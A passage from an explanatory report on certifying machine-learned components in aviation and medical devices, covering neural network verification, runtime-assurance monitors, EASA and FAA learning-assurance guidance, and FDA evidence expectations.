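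*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = 4*a* + 3*b*

The engineers want to prove that the correction never exceeds 10 degrees. The verifier first carries the whole range of inputs through the network. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 2, so *y* can be at most 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 14. This bound is too high to prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because *a* and *b* can never both be 2. The verifier therefore splits the region:

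| Offset *x* | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 8 |

The correction never exceeds 8 degrees, which proves the property for every offset in the range. If the limit were 7 degrees, the verifier could return *x* = 2 as a counterexample. On a large network, the verifier may run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

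The splitting is the slow part. Each neuron of this kind either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which neurons do which, standard methods can easily handle the linear arithmetic that remains. But *n* neurons can form up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> such patterns, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this growth limited early tools.

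In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier that puts off each split until the split is needed. They tried it on the 45 networks, of 300 neurons each, in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter and scores five possible turn advisories. The researchers wrote ten properties, one of which requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Some proofs took seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

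These networks are now an easy benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter, so engineers can replay it and decide whether the network or the property is at fault.

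### How far the tools reach now

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. Its results varied a great deal from task to task:

| Task | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft, with generated pictures | 59 | 1 | 0 |
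| Detecting objects with a simplified network | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifying pictures, with problems chosen to include hard ones | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 |

No tool in the competition proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, whose job is closest to the sign reader's. Those networks use mostly binary weights, so the tools may do better on ordinary image networks. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allowed changes to only a single pixel.

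Most of the image properties require the answer to stay the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than a small amount. For one classifier, the limit was 2 levels out of 255. It classified 85.37% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 60.28%, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier would stay right under every permitted change, and for another 14.33% the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

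Such a proof is much stronger than a test of the same picture, but it covers only that picture and nearly identical ones. A team that wants to claim a failure rate on new pictures still needs as many independent test pictures as it would without the proof. The proof also doesn't cover snow on a sign, which changes many pixels by far more than 2 levels.

The taxiing benchmark comes closer to verifying a useful property of a camera system. It puts an image generator in front of the steering network. The combined network takes the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so a verifier can cover every image the generator could produce for a stretch of taxiway. The proof does not cover snow, however, if the generator never produces images of it.

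### What credit a proof earns

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a company use proofs in place of some reviews and tests, as Airbus did with unit proof. The company must state the property it wants to prove in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it could be false. The company must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer.

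Soundness is a practical problem for network verifiers. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool with a bug produced most of these answers, but even α,β-CROWN had one. The scoring can also miss false proofs, because the organisers penalise a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs, while no other tool reported more than 123. The results can't show whether ACT is better at these problems or wrong about some of them.

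The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. A company could then concentrate on showing that the small checker is correct, and it would matter less how the verifier was written. This is already relevant because an AI coding assistant wrote the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months, and the tool had no penalised answers.

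Rounding creates another gap, because many verifiers treat numbers as exact but the aircraft's computer rounds them. If the limit on steering corrections is 10 degrees and the proof shows they never exceed 8, rounding hardly matters, but engineers have to account for it if the proven bound is 9.999999 degrees.

The hardest condition for a learned component to meet is having complete requirements. A company that replaces low-level tests with proofs can't measure structural coverage in the usual way, so under DO-333, it must show, among other things, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. Ten properties of ACAS Xu don't meet this condition because they don't specify the right advisory for most encounters. Complete requirements are even harder to write for an image model, because nobody can define a sign or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

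### Storing the right answer for every known error

Collision avoidance is unusual because it has a complete specification. Its designers calculated a table of the best advisory for each combination of inputs on a grid. Engineers used neural networks only because the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use the table to remove the network's errors. They worked with two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Their method has four steps:

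1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run the networks on every entry again and record each wrong answer.
3. Store the right answers for those entries in a much smaller table.
4. In flight, look in the small table first, and use the network only if the input isn't there.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
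| Average share that the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size of networks and small table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The team could legitimately train and test the network on the same data, although this would normally be a serious mistake, because the data contain every input that the finished system will look up. Checking all 36.5 million entries would take about half an hour at the speed the researchers measured on a workstation, so no sampling is necessary. With a less accurate network, the system would be just as correct but would need a larger table of errors.

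The guarantee of 100% correctness means only that the system agrees with the original table at the grid points, not that the table's advice is good. Real encounters fall between grid points. The system rounds them to the nearest one, whereas the original design interpolates between neighbouring entries, so the two could give different advice near the boundary between "climb" and "descend". Christensen and colleagues also caution that the full collision-avoidance systems have far more states than these simplified ones, so their error tables would be considerably larger.

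An earlier design from 2021, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, used proof to cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided a reduced input space into 304,000 boxes and ran verifiers, including Reluplex, to check that the network's advice was acceptable throughout each box. When they couldn't prove this for a box, they stored the table's entries for it. This guarantee is stronger, but they obtained it only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

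Neither design would work for the sign reader. Nobody has a table of right answers for every possible picture, so nobody can list the model's errors in advance.

### The Simplex pattern

If engineers can't remove the errors beforehand, they can try to catch dangerous ones in operation. In the Simplex pattern, a learned component performs the task while a simpler monitor watches it and can hand control to a fallback. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, describes the pattern's parts.

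Suppose a learned component controls the speed of an aircraft that taxis by itself, and the danger is that the aircraft crosses a holding line without permission. The system could repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. Input checks confirm that the speed and position data are valid and recent.
2. The learned component looks at the camera picture and proposes a speed.
3. The monitor looks up the distance to the next holding line in an airport database and compares it with the distance that the aircraft needs to stop.
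4. If there is enough room, the switch passes on the learned component's command.
5. Otherwise the switch disconnects the learned component and the fallback applies the brakes.

At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *d*, the stopping distance is

*v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*d*)

Stopping from 10 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 2 m/s², takes 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If the position could be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor has to act at 45 metres. A reviewer can check this rule by reading it, and methods that fail on trained weights, such as traceability and MC/DC, work on it as usual.

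Aviation already uses this pattern. Brat and Pai cite a system on military aircraft that warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the pattern to a machine-learned taxiing component. Separate monitors use inertial sensors, satellite positioning and conventional computer vision, and a manager component can let the aircraft continue, slow it or stop it.

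### Where the effort goes

Brat and Pai's recommendations show how much work moves to the other parts:

| Part | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Input checks | Valid data reach the right functions |
| Monitor | Its limits follow from the safety analysis, and it acts in time under all foreseeable conditions |
| Switch | Changing over doesn't make the system unstable |
| Fallback | It is ready when needed, and safe from any state in which the monitor may call on it |

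They also recommend assuring the monitor to a level that matches the worst failure it is meant to prevent. If that failure is catastrophic, the monitor would need evidence comparable to level A. The fallback can be the most expensive part. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight must keep flying, so its fallback may need to be a complete conventional control system.

Sources disagree about how much assurance the learned component still needs. Standard F3269-21 from ASTM, an international standards body, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual design-time assurance or in combination with it. Brat and Pai reject its use as an alternative and want the usual obligations to stay in place as a second line of defence.

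A simple calculation supports them:

rate of unsafe outcomes = rate of unsafe commands × share that the monitor or fallback fails to stop

Suppose the limit is one unsafe outcome in 10 million hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to stop 1 unsafe command in 10,000. The learned component may then issue one unsafe command in 1,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, the team needs about 3,000 hours of testing to show this, compared with 30 million hours without a monitor. The team still has to do this testing because, if the component issued an unsafe command every hour, the same monitor and fallback would let through one every 10,000 hours, a thousand times the limit.

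The calculation also shows that a monitor helps much less if the same error can mislead both it and the learned component. Suppose 1 in 100 of the unsafe commands comes from a position error that also misleads the monitor. The system then has an unsafe outcome at least once in 100,000 hours, which is a hundred times the limit, however good the monitor is otherwise. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor and the fallback keep working in conditions that make the learned component fail.

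False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. A monitor that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour, so if 1 check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the aircraft will stop for no reason about once every three hours. An unnecessary stop on a runway is itself dangerous, and Collins Aerospace lists avoiding such stops among its goals. Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait longer before raising an alarm, but that leaves less time to act on real dangers. Brat and Pai suggest accepting more false alarms when the danger is greater, which makes sense only if the fallback is safer than continuing.

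Engineers have little published guidance on these choices. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found relatively little in the aviation literature on how a system's architecture affects its safety requirements or how easily it can be assured. In June 2026 the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a 2021–2024 project that assessed run-time assurance among other methods. The report recommends AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring, and concludes that integrating AI safely still requires significant advances in assurance and certification.

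### Two networks that check each other

A monitor for the sign reader is harder to build, because it must be able to find signs itself to tell whether the reader missed one. Dmitriev and colleagues used a second network to monitor the level C version of their sign reader, which can warn the crew or trigger the brakes. The design follows a workflow that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel proposed in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022).

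The two networks have different designs, and different people built them with different programming tools. The team trained one on pictures from the FlightGear simulator and the other on pictures from X-Plane. A conventional monitor compares their answers and blocks the output if they name different signs or if the boxes they predict around the sign overlap too little. The overlap must be at least 0.32 of the total area that the two boxes cover. Two equal square boxes pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width, because the overlap is then a third of the total area.

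The team argues that each network needs only level D, although the whole system meets level C. Of the 23 additional objectives it analysed, it met 14 directly and 4 by testing the model instead of the final program. It used the architecture to justify the remaining 5, which include tracing the weights to requirements and measuring test coverage. The team could not do these two things meaningfully for either network.

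This is a reasonable use of architecture, but the evidence for the monitor is thin. The team chose 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, not to catch a given share of errors. It doesn't report how often both networks make the same mistake, which determines how many errors get through, because the monitor can't detect a missed sign when both networks agree that there is no sign. If each network misses 1% of signs, both miss the same sign 1 time in 10,000 if the misses are independent, but at least 1 time in 200 if half of each network's misses come from the same difficult signs.

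Using different simulators makes some shared errors less likely. But both datasets follow the same list of airports, weather, times of day and distances, so a condition missing from the list could be missing from both. The design also doesn't obviously save work, since it replaces one level C network with two level D networks, two datasets and a monitor.

### Tasks without a simple monitor

A monitor can check what a system does more easily than what it perceives. The holding-line monitor works because the lines' locations are already in a database. It doesn't read signs, so it can't help with a temporary sign that isn't in the database. For obstacles, a radar could stop the aircraft for any solid object ahead without identifying it, but it would also stop for harmless ones.

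If a learned model sets the dose on an insulin pump, a separate limiter can block any dose above a safe maximum, much as the valve did on the painkiller pump. The limiter won't help a patient who gets too little insulin, so that failure needs another safeguard, such as an alarm based on a glucose sensor.

No simple program can recognise a tumour that a scan-reading model has missed. A doctor could read every scan as a fallback, but then the model saves little of the doctor's time. If the doctor reads only the scans that the model flags, nobody sees the tumours it missed. Evidence about missed tumours then has to come from testing the model on scans whose diagnosis is already known.

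## What do aviation authorities ask of learned components?

EASA asks for evidence of how a company managed its data and training, as well as evidence that the finished model works. The FAA agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide, and focuses more on the finished model. At first, both will accept only models whose weights stay fixed in service, and both want companies to start with functions whose failure would do little harm.

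### Learning assurance

Reviewers can't find errors by reading trained weights, so EASA decided to extend checking to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's reasoning at the time that the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen.

EASA calls the new activities "learning assurance". Under its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, a company must show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust enough.

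Learning assurance applies to a "machine-learning constituent", which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For the sign reader, the constituent is the network, the code that resizes the camera pictures, and the code that converts the network's numerical output into the name of a sign. Engineers check these parts together because a resizing error can cause misreadings as bad as those caused by poor weights.

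### The W-shaped process

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked out the process in two joint projects. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020, used a landing-guidance system as its example and concentrated on generalisation. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that spots other aircraft, and dealt with moving the model to the aircraft's computer, explaining its outputs and including it in the safety assessment. Daedalean was developing learned avionics to sell, so it had a commercial interest in a process that companies could follow. Cima and colleagues, who wrote the report on the second project, say the process has also worked in other aviation projects.

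The W consists of two Vs. In the first V, engineers work down from the requirements to the training and back up to a check of the trained model. In the second, they work down to a program for the aircraft's computer and back up to tests of the whole system. For the sign reader, the steps would be:

1. Engineers derive the component's requirements from those of the aircraft system, define its operating conditions and state what the data must contain.
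2. They collect, label and process the pictures, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, they choose the performance measures, the network designs to try, the rule for picking a winner, and the computers and software to train on.
4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and pick one.
5. They measure that model on the test set and pass its failures to the safety engineers, who work out what each kind of failure could do to the aircraft.
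6. They convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer.
7. They check that the program performs as well as the trained model did, runs fast enough and fits in memory.
8. In an independent check, someone confirms that the team used the right data at each step and that the data match the requirements.
9. The engineers connect the component to the rest of the system and test the system against its requirements.

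The third step comes before training so that the team can't choose its measure to suit the results. Suppose one model finds 95% of signs with four false alarms an hour, and another finds 92% with one false alarm an hour. A team that already prefers one model can easily think of a measure that favours it.

Conversion can change a model's answers. To save memory and time, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which allows at most 256 different values. If the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the engineers use 255 evenly spaced values, neighbouring values are 1/254 ≈ 0.0039 apart. A weight of −0.0137 then becomes −0.0118, a change of 14%. A reviewer who compares the code with the converted weights will find nothing wrong, because the code uses exactly those weights.

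The team therefore has to run the test pictures through both versions. If the trained model misses 9.6% of them and the converted one misses 10.3%, the converted model fails a 10% limit that the trained one met. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to compare the two at the level of the system or the software architecture, since checks on individual software and hardware items can't reveal the difference.

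The independent check of the data catches a different kind of mistake. Suppose someone merges two folders and puts 300 test pictures into the training set. The model's score goes up, so the developers have no reason to look for a problem. A second person who compares the lists of files will find the overlap.

### How the objectives compare with DO-178C

EASA labels its objectives with codes, such as DM-07 for data and LM-04 for learning. The table below pairs the main objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe with the closest ones in DO-178C. The matches are approximate because the two sets are based on different ways of building a product.

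| Learning assurance asks for | Closest DO-178C requirement | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the component, including its operating conditions | High-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable | Adds to it |
| Defined data quality, and checks that the data meet it (DM-07, DM-08) | None | New |
| Records that trace each model version back to the raw data | Low-level requirements and code trace to the requirements above them | Replaces it for the weights |
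| Performance measures, and results on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | Low-level requirements are accurate and comply with the high-level ones | Replaces review with measurement |
| A numerical bound on generalisation (LM-04), and tests of robustness | Tests cover the low-level requirements and the structure of the code | Partly replaces it |
| Evidence that conversion does not degrade the model (LM-06) | Code complies with the low-level requirements | Adds to it |
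| Identified training hardware and software, qualified if the company relies on them as evidence (LM-03) | Qualification of development tools | Extends it |

Traceability in DO-178C shows why a line of code exists, whereas in learning assurance it shows where a model came from. If the sign reader misses wet signs at dusk, engineers can look up the pictures used to train that version and discover that none showed those conditions. But the records won't reveal that the model also reacts to red trucks. None of these objectives fully replaces structural coverage, which exposes functions that nobody asked for.

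EASA also asks for explanations of the model's outputs, which DO-178C does not require. Developers and inspectors need to understand the model well enough to find faults, and pilots need information to help them decide whether to rely on an output. For instance, the sign reader could draw a box around the part of the camera picture that it read as a sign. When nobody can fully explain how a model works, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

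### How the demands grow with the danger

EASA adjusts its demands to how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the system has. It uses four broad AI levels. At level 0, the system processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions. At level 1 it assists people, at level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human involvement. The AI level is separate from the design assurance level (DAL), which still comes from the hazard assessment. Different versions of the sign reader would fall in different places:

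| What the sign reader does | AI level | DAL | Within EASA's initial limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the sign ahead, and pilots decide what to do | 1 | D | Yes |
| Brakes while pilots supervise, with effects no worse than major | 2 | C | Yes |
| Brakes while pilots supervise, with possibly catastrophic effects | 2 | A | No |
| Guides an aircraft with nobody aboard | 3 | Depends on the hazards | No |

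According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept learned components that contain level A or B items. It also will not lower a component's assurance level just because the component is part of a larger system. A company building a level C system from two level D networks, as in the design described earlier, would therefore have to use the monitor and the differences between the networks to justify the lower level.

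The same principle applies to the tools that companies use. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. For example, a program that labels pictures of signs could go unqualified if people checked every label, but a company that relied on unchecked labels would have to qualify the program to a level that matched the risk.

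### Where the European rules stand

EASA's guidance on learned components is further along than its rules. Companies can already use Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, which covers AI levels 1 and 2. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can apply these objectives to a project through a certification review item, a document about how one applicant will handle an unusual question.

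The rules are still proposals. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the proposal is based on Issue 02. It deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled answers.

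EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that companies would have to keep their datasets independent of one another and show that the data represent the operating conditions. They could not let a safety-related model keep learning in service, but they could retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. They would also have to monitor the component for falling performance in service.

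The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was also still to come. It will link the general framework to the existing regulations for each area of aviation, so an aircraft manufacturer cannot tell from the first proposal alone which of its current obligations will change.

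The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out the sign reader and almost every other deep network, however well it performed. EASA's approach is more practical because it lets a company use other safeguards when it can't fully explain a system's decisions, as long as it shows that those safeguards work.

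On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Issue 03 is the last Concept Paper in EASA's current plan. Since the rulemaking task is based on Issue 02, binding rules for level 3 are unlikely to follow soon.

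### The joint standard and its limits

Companies would normally meet such rules by following an industry standard. For learned components, the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is still writing one, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page for *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later, so the first companies to apply the standard may have to do so without them.

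The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that takes place before the component enters service, and only components up to level C. If the hazard assessment assigns level A or B, a company cannot use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

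The exclusion of reinforcement learning has more to do with how a model is trained than with whether it changes in flight. A company can freeze the model after training, just as it can freeze the sign reader. But the model learns from simulated experience and rewards rather than a fixed set of labelled examples, so many of the data checks described above don't apply. The committee is preparing an analysis of the gaps for mid-2027 and plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue.

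NPA 2025-07 covers unsupervised learning, which the first issue of the joint standard does not, so a company with an unsupervised component could come under EASA's framework before it has a joint standard to follow. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is examining in separate reports.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, argues that existing regulations for aircraft systems should be adequate for fixed models. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, however it is built. But the roadmap accepts that the detailed software guidance, with its traceability rules, is inadequate for learned components.

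A company that wants to use a learned component therefore agrees with the FAA on what evidence to provide, and they record the agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins did this for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow them. Collins used a small neural network to replace an algorithm that needed a lot of computing. It chose this function partly because it was level D, so Collins and the FAA could work out the new kinds of evidence with little risk to flights.

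Collins first sent the FAA a white paper that described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. The FAA approved the issue paper, which applies to several of its technical standard orders (minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment). The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

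This is a real precedent, but for an unusually easy case. The network replaces a slower existing algorithm, which engineers can in principle run on the ground to get the right answer for any input and create as many test cases as they like. Nobody has such an algorithm for reading signs. The roadmap separates fast substitutes for known equations from models that interpret images or perceive their surroundings, and the sign reader is in the second, harder group.

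The FAA planned to turn lessons from several projects into position papers on particular uses and eventually advisory circulars, but it gave no date for the circulars. The roadmap estimates that, with focused research, agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It also suggests gaining experience on small uncrewed aircraft, where level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control.

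### Why level D suits the existing rules

Dmitriev and colleagues, in their 2022 study of low-criticality systems, went through DO-178C objective by objective. Level D has nine verification objectives, and the study explains how a learned component can deal with each one:

| Level D objective | How a learned component meets it |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements comply with the system's requirements | Automatically, because one set of written requirements serves as both |
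| High-level requirements trace to the system's requirements | Automatically, for the same reason |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | People review the text |
| The program complies with the high-level requirements | Ordinary requirements-based tests |
| The program is robust | Tests with abnormal inputs |
| The program suits its computer | Tests on that computer |
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | People compare the tests with the requirements |
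| Parameter data files are correct and complete | Does not apply if the weights are part of the design |
| Barriers between software of different levels work | Does not apply if all the software is level D |

Which DO-178C objectives apply to a trained model depends on how developers classify it. A parameter file holds settings that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, and a set of trained weights fits that description well. But DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which is impossible for a large network. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives.

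The hardware rules give the same result. If a company builds the network into a special-purpose chip, the aviation standard for electronic hardware does not require detailed traceability at level D, and the coverage rules don't apply. At level C and above, objectives apply to low-level requirements, so the approach needs additional arguments.

The study shows that a company can comply at level D, but compliance alone is little evidence of the model's quality. None of the nine objectives covers the training data or specifies how many pictures a test needs. A team could write the requirement "the component shall recognise holding-position signs in fog", test the component on a few foggy pictures and meet the objective. The FAA was right to obtain information about training data from Collins, even though the cruise-level function was only level D.

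### Six characteristics of a finished model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that show whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each of them and then provide evidence from the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the definitions, and the questions for the sign reader show how a company might apply them:

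| Characteristic | Definition | Question for the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | How many signs in the pictures used to build it does it read correctly? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operating conditions | What does it report when there is no sign, or when snow covers one? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | How many signs will it miss on new approaches? |
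| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How sure can the crew or the engineers be of an answer? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Does a slightly darker picture produce a different answer? |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Do the data include wet signs at dusk? |

The definitions leave some points unsettled. "Level of confidence" could refer to each answer or to the estimate of the model's overall error rate, and these need different tests. The FAA also calls every output outside the operating conditions unintended behaviour, which doesn't cover errors within those conditions, such as mistaking a truck for a sign on a clear day. Applicants will have to settle such points in their issue papers.

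### Process or product?

The FAA is concerned that the draft joint standard stresses the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. This concern is reasonable because a company can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still end up with a poor model, since no step guarantees correct weights. In conventional development, evidence about the process includes records of people reviewing the requirements, design and code, so it is partly evidence about the product. Training records show which images went into a model, but not how the model handles new ones.

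EASA argues for process evidence on the grounds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. For example, if a model reads 97% of test signs correctly, the figure means little unless the evaluator knows that the developers kept the test pictures out of training and did not try 20 models until one passed. The evaluator can't establish either fact by examining the finished weights. The authority could order new pictures and test the model itself, but it would still need a definition of the operating conditions to know what to photograph.

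Process records also help evaluators decide what to test. A random sample of 1,000 approaches might include no wet signs at dusk. An evaluator who sees from the records that the training data lack them can ask for a test that includes them.

The positions are closer than the dispute suggests. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as performance-based, with thresholds the model has to meet. EASA prefers that companies rely as little as possible on the training environment and focus on the frozen model and its integration. The FAA can't judge data completeness from a finished model, so it needs records of the data too.

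The level determines which evidence should count for more. For a failure rated minor, a company may be able to collect enough realistic tests to measure the failure rate directly, and those results should outweigh the training records. At levels A and B, no practical amount of testing can show that a component meets the target, so the argument would have to rely heavily on process evidence, but the committee has no agreed process for those levels.

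The difference matters for companies that adapt existing networks. Developers often take a network that another organisation trained on millions of general pictures and train it further on a few thousand of their own. If the original records are missing, the company can't trace the model back to all its raw data, however well the adapted model performs. An evaluation centred on the finished model would give the company a better chance of approval, if it could show that the data cover the operating conditions.

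Neither the FAA nor EASA has committed to accepting the joint standard. EASA wants it to be ready in time for its own rulemaking, to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. If the two authorities' requirements differ, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the duplicated cost could keep companies from using machine learning at all, and recommend pilot projects in which the FAA and EASA review the same component together.

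## What do medical device regulators ask of learned components?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants manufacturers to measure how accurate a learned component is on patients whose data were not used to develop it, and to show that people can use it safely. It also wants a description of the model and its training, but manufacturers do not have to trace the weights to requirements. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on future changes and the tests each new version must pass.

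### Three kinds of evidence

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

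Suppose a company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and alerts a radiologist. Its evidence would fall into three groups:

| Evidence | What it has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification and validation | The program meets its requirements | Each alert reaches the right patient's record |
| Performance validation | The device is accurate on the patients it is meant for | Its answers match the diagnoses for X-rays from new hospitals |
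| Tests with users | People understand the output and act on it correctly | Radiologists don't take "no alert" to mean "healthy" |

IEC 62304 and its safety classes cover only the software work in the first row. The FDA requires formal tests with users, called human factors validation, if a user's mistake could cause serious harm. Manufacturers of other devices can choose a lighter usability test.

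When a doctor makes the final decision, the model's accuracy alone is not enough evidence. Radiologists might find 85% of collapsed lungs without the software, and the software might find 90% on its own. Together they might find 93%, or fewer than 90% if the radiologists dismiss correct alerts. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance covering the whole life of such devices, therefore treats reader studies as the usual main evidence for software that helps doctors interpret images. These studies compare how well doctors interpret images with and without the device.

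### Is the lifecycle guidance final?

The FDA published the lifecycle guidance as a draft in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, labeled "Not for implementation" on the FDA's website. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the final version only on its B-list, for documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

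Some reports that the FDA's draft life cycle guidance is final probably confuse it with the separate guidance on change control plans. Fox's *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*, for example, uses "life cycle" in its headline but covers the change control guidance. Even final guidance would be a set of recommendations, and manufacturers could satisfy the law in other ways. The draft still shows what FDA reviewers look for, since the FDA based it partly on devices it had already reviewed.

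### Independent data and a trustworthy diagnosis

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse sites in the United States may be appropriate. A model can learn features of one hospital's equipment that have nothing to do with disease. For example, if doctors put a ruler beside a mole only when they suspect melanoma, a model can learn to detect rulers. It would still score well on other pictures from the same clinic, because rulers appear beside suspected melanomas in those pictures too.

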